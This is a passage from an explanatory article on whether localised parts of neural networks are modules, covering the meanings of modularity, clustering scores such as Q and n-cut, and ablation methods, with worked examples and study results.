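# Whether localised components of neural networks are modules: what ablation and transfer tests show

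## What does calling part of a neural network a module claim?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers adjusted by training, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers often find a part of a trained network that seems to serve one purpose, such as a few thousand units that matter for arithmetic, and many of them call that part a module. In engineering, the word implies that someone can test the part on its own, replace it without changing the rest of the machine, or fit it into another machine. Researchers who call part of a neural network a module usually have evidence for only some of these properties, and which ones varies from study to study.

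A component is any part of a neural network that someone can single out, whether one unit, a set of connections or a whole block, whatever it does. Calling a component a module also claims that it has a function of its own and some independence from the rest of the network. "Some independence" can mean at least five things.

### Neurons, layers and activations

A neuron in an artificial network multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The output is the neuron's activation. Each layer of neurons takes its inputs from the layer before. Training changes the weights in small steps to bring the last layer's output closer to the right answer. In a recurrent network, the same layer runs repeatedly, and its input at each step includes its own previous output.

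A layer's activations at one moment form a vector, a list of numbers that gives a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Information can lie along one of these axes or along a direction that is a weighted mix of many neurons. A set of such directions spans a subspace.

Most current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has a vector that every layer updates. A layer has two kinds of parts. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text, for instance from a noun to the verb that must agree with it. A feed-forward block then works on each position separately, expanding the vector into a much longer list of activations and projecting that list back down. "Neuron" in a language model usually means one entry in the longer list. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues,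 2026) examines six models, each with between 24 and 123 billion parameters, mostly weights, and roughly 1.3 to 2.5 million neurons in this sense.

### Where the word comes from

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon gave the classic account of semi-independent parts. He explained why so many complex systems consist of subsystems partly through a story about two watchmakers. Hora builds a thousand-part watch out of small stable subassemblies, while Tempus builds the same watch in one go and his unfinished work falls to pieces whenever he is interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus needs about four thousand times as long per watch. On this argument, systems with stable intermediate parts are the ones that have had time to evolve.

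Simon called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfect outer insulation, good walls between rooms, and flimsy partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Let r<sub>ij</sub> be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference in temperature. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large values in the matrix of these rates fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every value outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. Each room therefore settles to its own temperature almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run the rooms affect one another, but only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe what happens.

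This definition concerns only how strongly parts interact. It doesn't require them to have functions, and the rooms have none. It applies only in part to neural networks, because a feed-forward network handles each input in a single pass and has no long run in which anything could settle. The matrix still applies, with its dense blocks and sparse entries elsewhere.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor's notion of a module comes from psychology and is much more demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists the nine features from his 1983 book: domain specificity, mandatory operation, limited access for the rest of the mind, speed, informational encapsulation, shallow outputs, fixed neural architecture, characteristic patterns of breakdown, and a characteristic course of development. A system is modular if it has most of these to an appreciable degree, and encapsulation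 matters more than the others.

A system is more domain-specific the narrower the range of inputs it can process. It is encapsulated if, while it works, it can consult only its inputs and its own private store of information. The standard illustration of encapsulation is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, because the process that produces the appearance has no access to the measurement. A system can have one property without the other. For example, a face recogniser that drew on everything its owner believed would be domain-specific but not encapsulated at all.

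Encapsulation is a hard condition for a part of a transformer to meet. Every attention head and feed-forward block reads a vector to which all the earlier ones have added their output, so a researcher would have to show that the component's weights pick up only a small part of that vector. Han and colleagues call sets of neurons "modular" when they overlap little across kinds of task and removing them has separate effects, and they do not test for encapsulation.

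The meaning of "module" began to loosen well before language models. Peter Carruthers, who argued in 2006 that the whole mind is modular, gave up encapsulation in Fodor's strict sense, and then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, domain specificity and dedicated circuitry as well. He mainly kept the claims that damage can impair a module selectively and that other systems cannot inspect its workings. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, went further and took functional specialisation as the core of the idea. This looser notion explains much less than Fodor's, which would explain why damage to one system leaves others intact, since his modules do not depend on each other's information.

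### Features, circuits, special neurons and experts

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks produce their outputs, have their own names for components. Some of these names sound similar in meaning to "module" but imply less about the component.

Olah and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, define a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, a linear combination of neurons that researchers can study and understand. An edge detector in a vision network is one example. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) give another, a direction that stands for the Golden Gate Bridge. They add that features do not match neurons one to one, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Calling a direction a feature asserts that it has an identifiable meaning, but leaves open whether any ability depends on it and whether it is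 cut off from the rest of the network.

Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a set of features together with the weights that join them. Calling it the circuit for some behaviour asserts that these parts, connected this way, carry out that behaviour. The same parts may also carry out other behaviours, so a circuit becomes a candidate module only after someone has looked at those too. Olah and colleagues also proposed that similar features and circuits appear in different models, which they call universality, and they presented all of these ideas as speculative.

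The term "knowledge neuron" comes from Dai and colleagues (2022). Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, describe these as neurons whose activity correlates with a particular fact and whose suppression makes the model worse at recalling it. The suppression result is a causal finding about one function. It would support modularity only if researchers also found that other facts and abilities survive the suppression. A skill neuron is one whose activation predicts the right answer on some task. This is a correlation, though researchers may then test it by intervention.

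Experts are different again, because designers build them in. A mixture-of-experts layer contains several feed-forward blocks side by side, and a small learned function, the router, sends each token to a few of them. The main motive, as Han and colleagues note, has been efficiency, since the layer uses fewer parameters on each token. The blocks are separate before training begins, when their weights are random and they have no function, so the name "expert" describes what designers hope the blocks will become.

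### Five claims that go by one name

| Claim | What it says about a component | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Structural separation | Its connections are dense inside and sparse to the rest | The weights |
| Selectivity | It is more active for one kind of input or task than for others | Recorded activations |
| Causal specificity | Ablating it harms one function much more than others | Ablation, with several functions measured |
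| Reuse or standalone use | It still does its job in a new task, in a new network or alone | Transfer tests |
| Stability | The same procedure finds it again in other data, training runs or models | Repetition |

Ablation means removing or replacing a component's activity or weights and measuring what the network can no longer do.

Structurally separate parts of a network need not be selective. If two small networks are trained on the same mixture of tasks and their outputs are averaged, the pair can be called a single network. No connection runs between its halves, yet each half responds to every task. Nor does selectivity require separation, since a neuron that receives input from every neuron in the previous layer may still fire only for French. Physical position can also be confused with structural separation. Armstrong and colleagues found neurons selective for particular languages scattered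 so finely through three models that no group of 128 neighbouring neurons was free of them. This matters for compression methods, which treat neighbours alike, but it is not evidence about connections, because shuffling a layer's neurons along with their weights does not change what the network computes.

Selectivity is also easy to confuse with decodability, which is whether a simple classifier can read a property off the activations. Armstrong and colleagues could tell from the activations, with over 85 per cent accuracy, which of four academic subjects a question belonged to. They then computed how each neuron's average activity was divided among the subjects. A neuron that responds equally to all four subjects has a share of 25 per cent for each. None of the 939,008 neurons had a share above 60 per cent for any subject.

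A toy calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose 1,000 neurons each have an average activation of 1.00 on history questions and 1.05 on biology questions, and vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. Only about 51 per cent of each neuron's activity comes from biology questions. But their summed activation averages 50 higher on biology questions, with a standard deviation of only about 16, so a threshold halfway between the two averages sorts about 94 per cent of questions correctly even though no neuron is dedicated to either subject.

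People more often confuse selectivity with causal specificity, because a neuron that fires for one language is easy to mistake for one that the language needs. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, masked neurons in a LLaMA 2 model that they had chosen by two methods. The first, LAPE, picks neurons by how often they are active in each language. Masking its English neurons left the score on an English test at 45.8 per cent, to one decimal place, whereas masking the same number of neurons at random lowered it to 42.5. Their own method traces each output back through the network to the neurons that contributed to it. Masking the Vietnamese neurons found that way cut the score on a Vietnamese test from 37.2 to 22.3 per cent, about what guessing among four answers would yield, but it also cut the English score from 45.8 to 35.2. Le and Li describe such neurons as selective but not exclusive, and the English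 loss is large enough that calling them a "Vietnamese module" would overstate their specificity.

The reason for the gap is visible in the formula that Han and colleagues use to estimate how much a neuron i matters for a task:

attribution<sub>i</sub> = (z<sub>i</sub><sup>original</sup> − z<sub>i</sub><sup>alternative</sup>) · ∇<sub>i</sub>L

Here z is the neuron's activation on two versions of a problem with different right answers, such as "the keys on the table" and "the key on the table". The last term, ∇<sub>i</sub>L, is the gradient, which measures how much the preference for one answer over the other changes when the neuron's activation changes. A neuron may fire strongly on every English sentence and still score zero, either because it fires equally for "key" and "keys" or because its activation doesn't affect the choice of verb. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. In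 *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real? (2026)*, only Chinese was reliably localisable when the ranking used gradient times activation, and that asymmetry between languages flipped under a different measure.

Near-perfect selectivity does not imply control. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis (2026)* lists neurons whose scores separate Arabic from other languages without error, but reports that no single neuron controls the output language. Conversely, a neuron could be equally active on Spanish and English text while its outgoing weights affect nothing except Spanish verb endings. Ablating the neuron would reveal this effect, which would not show up in a recording of its average activity.

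Some uses of "modular" concern representations alone. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, deleted the direction for one visual concept, such as the layout of shapes in an image, and checked whether classifiers could still detect the other concepts. They could, so the systems passed the test called "is modular". The systems fell short on a separate test of whether deleting a concept disrupts only the predictions that depend on it.

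A component can have either causal specificity or standalone use without the other. Suppose a component near the output converts an internal representation of an answer into Spanish words. Ablating it would ruin the network's Spanish and leave everything else intact, but run alone it would produce nothing useful, because it would have no answer to convert. If a network instead had two copies of the same adding circuit, and either could do the sums, each would work alone but ablating just one would do no harm. Fodor thought standalone behaviour mattered a great deal. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that successful science needs subsystems that behave in isolation much as they do in place.

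Stability alone is the weakest guide to function. Language models contain a few neurons with very high activity on all text. A search for the neurons most active on Chinese, or on computer code, will return these same neurons from one data set after another. Masking them damages every domain at once, so Armstrong and colleagues removed the top 0.1 per cent of neurons by average activity before their analysis. A component can also be causally specific but unstable, if retraining the same design from different random weights spreads the function over other parts. Neuron 512 has no particular relation to neuron 512 across training runs, but the organisation can recur, for instance which tasks share neurons with which.

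### Measuring overlap

Claims that two abilities use "the same" or "different" neurons rest on a count of shared members. The usual measure is the Jaccard index. For two sets A and B,

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

that is, the number of members in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It is 0 for sets with nothing in common and 1 for identical sets. If someone draws the two sets at random from N neurons, the expected number of shared members is |A| · |B| / N.

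Suppose a network has 1,000,000 neurons, and a researcher picks the 1,000 most important for addition and the 1,000 most important for multiplication. The two sets share 229 neurons, nearly a quarter of each set. Together they contain 1,000 + 1,000 − 229 = 1,771 different neurons, so J = 229 / 1,771, or about 0.13. This is far more overlap than chance would produce, even though 0.13 sounds low. Two sets of 1,000 drawn at random would share 1,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 1 neuron on average, a J of about 0.0005. They would share six or more less than once in a thousand draws.

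These proportions are close to real ones. Han and colleagues took the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each of 46 tasks and found an average J of 12.9 per cent between tasks of the same broad kind and 3.0 per cent between tasks of different kinds. The smaller figure means that two sets of 1,000 neurons share about 58, far more than the one expected by chance. Such sets can fairly be called largely distinct, but not independent. However, important neurons tend to cluster in certain layers, which raises the overlap expected by chance. If both sets in the example came from the same tenth of the network, they would share ten neurons by chance instead of one.

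The index also depends on how many neurons the researcher keeps. When both sets hold a fraction p of the network, chance gives J of roughly p / (2 − p), which is 0.0005 for the top 0.1 per cent and about 0.026 for the top 5 per cent. Unequal set sizes also limit J. If B has 100 members and all of them lie inside an A of 1,000, J is only 0.1. A report of low overlap is therefore hard to interpret without the set sizes. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization (2026)* keeps the top 1 per cent of channels (its units of activation) for each pairing of language and subject, which gives a chance level of about 0.005. Overlap between languages was generally low, even for the same subject, while channels were partly reused across subjects within one language.

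The selection rule can even produce low overlap. The sets of neurons that Armstrong and colleagues chose for English, Spanish, Chinese and code have a J below 0.003, lower than two random sets of that size would have. They picked neurons by each category's share of the neuron's activity. These shares add up to one, so a neuron with a large share for Chinese has little left for Spanish. Low overlap also did not show what each set was for. Masking the code neurons lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems, written in English, by 16 to 24 percentage points more than masking random neurons did, although mathematics was not one of the four categories used to label the neurons.

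## Can modules be found from the pattern of connections?

Researchers can use a neural network's weights alone to check whether its connections fall into separate groups, without running the network. Network scientists already had methods for finding groups in webs of connections such as friendships. Around 2020, researchers began applying these methods to trained neural networks, hoping that tightly connected groups of neurons would also have separate functions.

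### Turning a network into a graph

A graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by edges, and each edge can have a number for its strength. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, made each neuron a node. They joined neurons in adjacent layers by an edge whose strength is the absolute value of the weight between them, so a weight of −2 counts as much as a weight of 2. They left out the biases, the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums.

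Convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights across an image, need a different rule. Each node is a channel, which is the whole output of one filter. The strength of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute weights in the grid that links them.

### Newman's Q

The most widely used score for a division into groups is Q, which comes from the physicist Mark Newman. Let A<sub>ij</sub> be the strength of the edge between nodes i and j, d<sub>i</sub> the total strength of the edges at node i (its degree), and m the total strength of all edges. Then

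Q = (1/2m) Σ<sub>ij</sub> (A<sub>ij</sub> − d<sub>i</sub>d<sub>j</sub>/2m) δ(g<sub>i</sub>, g<sub>j</sub>)

where g<sub>i</sub> is the group of node i, and δ is 1 if the two nodes share a group and 0 otherwise. The term d<sub>i</sub>d<sub>j</sub>/2m is the strength one would expect between i and j if someone rewired the graph at random but kept every node's degree. Q is therefore the share of connection strength that lies inside groups, minus the share expected by chance.

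Suppose two triangles are joined by a single edge, and every edge has strength 1. Of the 7 edges, 6 lie inside a triangle. Each triangle has half of the total degree (7 out of 14), so by chance a quarter of the edges would fall inside each triangle, or half in total. Q is the actual fraction minus the fraction expected by chance, 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36. If one of the two linking nodes moves to the other group, Q falls to about 0.12, and if all six nodes form one group, Q is 0. For g groups of equal size, Q can't exceed 1 − 1/g, so the limit for two groups is 0.5.

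### The normalised cut and spectral clustering

Filan and colleagues used a different score, the normalised cut or n-cut. For a division into groups X<sub>1</sub> to X<sub>k</sub>,

n-cut = Σ<sub>i</sub> W(X<sub>i</sub>, rest) / vol(X<sub>i</sub>)

W is the total strength of the edges that leave the group, and vol is the sum of its members' degrees. A lower n-cut means the groups are more cleanly separated. Each triangle in the example has one edge leaving it and a volume of 7, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29. If we pick a group at random, then pick one of the edge-ends attached to its members with probability proportional to the edge's strength, the chance that this edge leaves the group is n-cut/k, where k is the number of groups. In the example, this is 1/7.

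Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is computationally intractable for large graphs, so Filan and colleagues approximated it by spectral clustering:

1. Put the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D, subtract A to get L = D − A, and divide each row by that neuron's degree.
2. Find the k eigenvectors of the result with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron, and a small eigenvalue means that strongly connected neurons get similar numbers.
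3. Use a neuron's k numbers as its coordinates in a k-dimensional space.
4. Sort these points into k clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves the centres to the middle of their points, and repeats.

For the two triangles, the first eigenvector has the same value at every node, so it can't help separate them. The second gives the nodes of one triangle the values 1, 1 and 0.59, and those of the other −0.59, −1 and −1. The two linking nodes have the values closest to the boundary, 0.59 and −0.59, and k-means separates the triangles.

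### Trained networks against shuffled ones

Uneven weights can produce clusters by accident, since a few very strong connections are enough to group some neurons together. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each trained network with copies whose weights they had randomly shuffled within each layer. They used 12 clusters and 50 shuffles, or 100 shuffles for the large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They pruned some networks, removing 90 per cent of the weights, and trained others with dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training.

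| Network and training data | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled (mean) | Trained network below all its shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, pruned, with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG (convolutional), small photographs, pruned | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
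| Same, with dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 7.80 | 8.21 | 1 of 1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.13 | 4.19 | 1 of 1 |

Training often makes networks more clusterable than chance, but the differences are modest. In the pruned digit network with dropout, about 70 per cent (8.35/12) of a typical cluster's connection strength leads outside it, against 77 per cent after shuffling. In an earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020) called such networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". ResNet-50's n-cut is just 1.4 per cent below that of its shuffled copies, and the result is statistically clear only because those copies hardly differ from one another.

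Other experiments tested where the clusters come from. One data set placed two digits side by side and labelled each pair with the last digit of its sum, so that a network could process the halves separately before combining them. Pruned networks trained on it had an n-cut of 8.46, compared with 9.18 after shuffling. When both halves showed the same digit and the label was that digit, the n-cuts were closer, at 8.92 before shuffling and 9.04 after. This fits the idea that separable subtasks produce separate groups.

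Filan and colleagues also trained networks on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines, expecting different regions to specialise in each kind of picture and lower the n-cut. The mixture instead gave an n-cut of 7.96, between the values for lines alone (7.36) and digits alone (8.88). In another test, they trained networks on pure noise with random labels. Networks that failed to learn the labels were no more clusterable than their shuffles, whereas all ten networks that memorised a smaller set without dropout were more clusterable than theirs. Clustering therefore depends on learning, not just on the training procedure. But random labels have no subtasks to divide up, so clustering alone can't show that a network has divided its task into parts.

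### Do the clusters have functions?

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested this directly in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They split every cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer. In their first test, they set all weights into and out of a piece to zero and measured the loss of accuracy. More pieces than chance would predict were unusually important, but the average result varied between networks. In VGG-16 on ImageNet, the average score for clusters built from weights corresponds to about one and a half times the damage from removing a random set. In a VGG trained on small photographs, it corresponds to about half the damage from removing a random set.

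Hod and colleagues also looked for causal specificity by comparing the damage across classes of image, such as dogs and lorries. On average, the damage was more even across classes when they ablated clusters than when they ablated random sets, in every network and with every clustering method. This was true even in VGG-16, where ablating clusters did more damage overall.

The evidence for shared function came from a third test, in which Hod and colleagues generated an image to excite all the neurons in a piece as strongly as possible. In two VGG networks trained on ImageNet, the weight-based pieces responded about 9 to 22 per cent more strongly than random sets of neurons. Hod and colleagues took this as a sign that the neurons in a piece detect related features of the input. They also grouped neurons by correlations in their activity, and in the VGG trained on small photographs these groups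 responded about twice as strongly as random sets. Part of that advantage comes from the grouping method, because neurons that vary together are easier to excite together. The smaller effect for weight-based pieces is more informative because they were found without using activations.

So the clusters have something in common, but it isn't the class of the image. Hod and colleagues present their method as a way to screen for groups worth studying, and it doesn't identify what any group does.

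### Similar inputs or similar effects

Grouping neurons by function requires deciding what makes two neurons alike. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, distinguished two kinds of similarity. Neurons can be alike "upstream", because the same inputs drive them, or "downstream", because they have the same effects on the output. For example, two neurons that both respond to a horizontal stroke at the top of a digit are nearly identical upstream, but they are unrelated downstream if one raises the network's score for 7 and the other lowers its score for 0.

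Lange and colleagues trained more than 300 fully connected networks on handwritten digits. For each hidden layer they computed how similar every pair of neurons was, and then searched for the division with the highest Q, treating similarity as edge strength. Their two upstream measures were the covariance of two neurons' activity over many images, and how similarly the neurons react to small changes in the pixels. The downstream measures were how similarly two neurons affect the last layer, and how far one neuron's effect on the training error depends on the other's activity. Each measure also had a normalised version,

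Ŝ<sub>ij</sub> = S<sub>ij</sub> / √(S<sub>ii</sub> S<sub>jj</sub>)

which removes differences in the neurons' overall scale.

The upstream measures mostly produced similar clusters of neurons, and so did the downstream measures. But the upstream clusters had little in common with the downstream ones, even in the same layer of the same network, and training made them only slightly more similar. The same was true of wider and deeper networks, although all of them were small and it isn't obvious that recognising digits has a modular solution. Anyone who calls a group of neurons "the module for X" should therefore state whether those neurons respond to X or affect it.

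Lange and colleagues had expected dropout to lower Q by spreading functions across many neurons. Instead, it raised Q more than either of the other training methods they tried, while the number of clusters hardly changed. They attribute the rise to neurons within a cluster becoming near-copies of one another, presumably so that one could stand in when another was switched off. The same redundancy may explain why dropout made the weight graphs of Filan and colleagues more clusterable. A network with many redundant neurons can therefore score highly on modularity without dividing work among its clusters.

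### Building the separation in

All the studies so far looked for groups in finished networks. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, instead built a network with two structural modules and tested whether this structure would lead to functional ones. Each module was a recurrent layer of 100 neurons, all connected to one another. A fraction p of the 10,000 possible connections ran from each module to the other.

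Each module saw its own handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the two digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if one was odd and the other even. This task is very easy to divide, because each module can recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd.

The degree of structural modularity follows directly from p. With n neurons in each module, there are 2n² connections inside the modules and 2pn² between them, so a share 1/(1 + p) lies inside. Chance would put half of the connections there, which gives

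Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q is 0 when the two modules are fully connected to each other and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the connections between them disappear.

Measuring specialisation was harder. A module's activity preserves so much of the original image that a newly trained output layer can read the digit from it even when the module's recurrent weights are random. Béna and Goodman therefore forced the activity through a bottleneck of five neurons, and retrained only the connections after it to name either the module's own digit or the other one. A second measure held one digit fixed, varied the other, and recorded how similar the module's activity remained. A third, based on weight masks, asked which module held the weights most useful for each digit. For each measure M they computed

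specialisation = (M<sub>own</sub> − M<sub>other</sub>) / (M<sub>own</sub> + M<sub>other</sub>)

which is 1 for a module concerned only with its own digit and 0 for one that treats both alike.

Under the bottleneck and correlation measures, specialisation began to rise only above a Q of 0.49, when fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections ran in each direction. Under the weight-mask measure, it rose gradually and was not substantial until Q reached about 0.4. A network with a Q of 0.35, which most people would call strongly modular, could show little or no specialisation.

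Part of this sharpness comes from the scale of Q, which rises only from 0.40 to 0.49 as the number of connections each way falls from about 1,100 to 100. But even 100 connections are a lot for transmitting a digit's identity. Identifying one digit out of ten takes only about 3.3 bits, and each connection carries a continuous value at several time steps. A small number of connections can therefore still pass all of one module's information to the other, and Q does not measure this because it only counts connections.

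Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, extended the experiment using modules of 25 neurons and replaced two of the measures. For the first new measure, they trained a separate network to read each digit from a module's activity. For the second, they trained a single reader on both modules and then silenced one module. Networks with a Q above 0.4 still showed only weak specialisation.

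Specialisation also depended on how scarce resources were and how separate the inputs were. Smaller modules and fewer connections between them encouraged it. When both modules received both digits, they specialised mainly if neither was large enough to recognise both alone. Specialisation disappeared when the two digits were usually the same, because either digit could then usually be predicted from the other.

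Specialisation also changed while a network processed a single input. It dropped as soon as densely linked modules began to communicate, so the same module could count as specialised at one step and not at the next. In some networks, one module made all the decisions while the other supplied information. This is a different kind of division of labour, but it scored low on the measures of specialisation because the deciding module could identify both digits.

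These two small modules show that function can't always be inferred from structure, even on a task that was close to the best case for that inference. But two modules on a toy task are too little evidence to estimate how often the inference fails in large networks.

### Do the weights define a unique graph?

A more basic objection to weight graphs is that networks computing the same function can have different graphs. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all of a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and its bias by 10 makes its output ten times larger on every input. If its outgoing weights are then divided by 10, the next layer receives the same input as before. The network still computes the same function, but the edge strengths in its graph have changed.

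Take a network with inputs x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, hidden ReLU neurons h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub>, outputs y<sub>1</sub> and y<sub>2</sub>, and no biases. Two chains run through it, from x<sub>1</sub> to h<sub>1</sub> to y<sub>1</sub> and from x<sub>2</sub> to h<sub>2</sub> to y<sub>2</sub>, and one extra connection runs from h<sub>1</sub> to y<sub>2</sub>. All five weights are 1. Treat each chain as a group:

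| Version of the same function | n-cut | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| h<sub>1</sub>: incoming weight × 10, outgoing weights ÷ 10 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| h<sub>1</sub>: incoming weight ÷ 10, outgoing weights × 10 | 1.05 | −0.02 |

The second version looks almost perfectly modular by n-cut and the third looks worse than a random split, although the two behave identically. The 2020 version of the Filan paper points out that multiplying every weight in the graph by the same number leaves n-cut unchanged, but rescaling a single neuron can still change it. Comparing the network with shuffled copies doesn't settle the matter either, because rescaling changes their weights too.

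Trained networks don't have arbitrary scales, though. Training often penalises the sum of squared weights. For a given function, this penalty is smallest when each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are equally large overall, so it pushes a network towards one of the many equivalent versions. This makes the graph less arbitrary in practice, but the score then partly reflects the penalty.

One remedy is to choose a standard version before measuring. When Filan and colleagues trained networks with an added penalty on poor clustering, they first rescaled every hidden neuron so that the squares of its incoming weights and bias summed to 2, and adjusted its outgoing weights to compensate. This stops a network from improving its score by rescaling alone. All three versions in the table then have an n-cut of 0.29. That value still depends on the chosen sum (a sum of 1 would give 0.40), but not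 on which version one starts from. In their main comparisons with shuffled networks, they used the trained weights unchanged, apart from a correction in networks with batch normalisation. That correction removes the arbitrary scale of the incoming weights, but leaves a second adjustable scale on each channel's output.

Other measures need no correction because rescaling doesn't affect them. A graph that records only whether each connection exists stays the same, because multiplying by a positive number leaves zero weights at zero and non-zero weights non-zero. The drawback is that all densely connected networks look the same in such a graph. Béna and Goodman computed Q from a graph of this kind. (Their 2021 network also used neurons for which this rescaling would change what the network computes.) The activity correlations in Hod and colleagues depend only on how inputs rank, from those that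 excite a neuron least to those that excite it most, and rescaling doesn't change this ranking. The normalised similarities in Lange and colleagues are also unaffected, because the scale factors cancel, but the unnormalised ones do change.

Lange and colleagues could therefore check whether scale matters in practice. Normalising usually made little difference to which neurons were grouped together, though it mattered more for the downstream measures when training strongly penalised large weights. This is some evidence that ordinary training doesn't produce extreme differences in scale, at least in small digit classifiers. They did not test graphs built from raw weights, so the evidence doesn't extend to those.

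Even a perfectly standardised graph would not show how the network uses its connections. A neuron with a large negative bias may never become active, yet the graph counts its edges in full. Activity correlations avoid this problem, but two groups that exchange no signals will still be correlated if they receive the same input. Measuring what passes between groups requires altering the activity of one and observing the effect on the other.

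More recent work has also shifted from how neurons are connected to how they are used. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing a network's weights into clusters harms accuracy and fails to give the clusters meaningful roles. The clustering penalty of Filan and colleagues had similarly reduced accuracy in pruned networks, where the n-cut fell from 7.11 to 5.51 and test accuracy from 93.4 to 89.6 per cent. The 2026 paper instead makes groups of neurons compete for inputs during training, so that only a few groups process each input, and reports near-baseline accuracy. It counts groups as specialised when their activations correlate with classes of input, which is evidence of selectivity but not of causal specificity.

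## What does removing a component show?

Researchers ablate a component, much as biologists knock out a gene, to find out what the network needs it for. The component's connections and activations don't show this. The result of an ablation also depends on what researchers put in the component's place, which tasks they test, and how the rest of the network responds.

A toy network can illustrate all three problems. It takes two written digits and computes their sum and whether the first is larger than the second. A reader R turns the written digits into numbers. Two identical adders, A1 and A2, each compute the sum, and the network outputs the larger of their results as its sum. A comparator C outputs 1 if the first number is larger and 0 otherwise. All pairs of digits from 0 to 9 are equally likely, and the intact network makes no mistakes.

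### What to put in the component's place

Every ablation replaces a component's activation with something else, because the next layer still needs an input. Here a(x) denotes the component's activation on input x. The table lists the usual replacements and how ablating A1 with each one affects addition.

| Method | Replacement for a(x) | Sums still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 100% |
| Mean | The average activation over many inputs (here 9) | 55% |
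| Resample | a(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random | 53% |
| Counterfactual | a(x′), where x′ is x with one relevant detail changed (here a new random first digit) | 55% |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage (here 0) | 100% |

A2 supplies the correct sum in every row, so the errors come from the replacement value. A constant 9 exceeds the true sum for 45 of the 100 pairs, and for those pairs the network outputs 9. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this kind of damage spoofing. Only deletion, their term for the loss of the component's information about the input, measures the component's importance.

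Setting an activation to zero is harmless here, but it can be the worst choice. If a neuron's activation is close to 5 on every input, later layers may rely on it as a constant, and they have never received a zero from it. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an attention head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on a given input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. But the mean can also be a value that never occurs, as when a neuron is always either −1 or 1. Resampling uses values that do occur, but it can combine ones that never occur together, such as 4 from A1 and 12 from A2. Counterfactual inputs reduce such conflicts because they differ only slightly from the original input, but the replacement then still carries information about that input.

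Li and Janson's remedy, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant a* that keeps the network's outputs as close as possible to the original ones. No other replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average, so they attribute any extra damage from other methods to spoofing. They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification (IOI) task. A typical prompt is "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Anna gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Tom". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 33 per cent as much as mean ablation and 18 per cent as much as resampling. On their account, most of the damage the older methods measured on this task came from spoofing. However, a constant fitted to a task can supply information the task always requires, such as that the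 answer is a name. A component that only supplied that information would look unimportant.

"Counterfactual ablation" can refer to two different experiments. In the IOI comparison, the alternative prompt contained unrelated names, and the damage was close to that from optimal ablation. Han and colleagues used alternative inputs with a different right answer, which did more damage than zero or mean ablation because it steers the model towards a specific mistake. They still found the same pattern across kinds of task with all three methods.

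The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the accuracy losses from the two methods. The losses correlated at 0.99 or above in most of the models, where units' average activations are very close to zero. The correlation was only 0.54 in GPT-2, where the averages are often far from zero.

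### Estimating an ablation from the gradient

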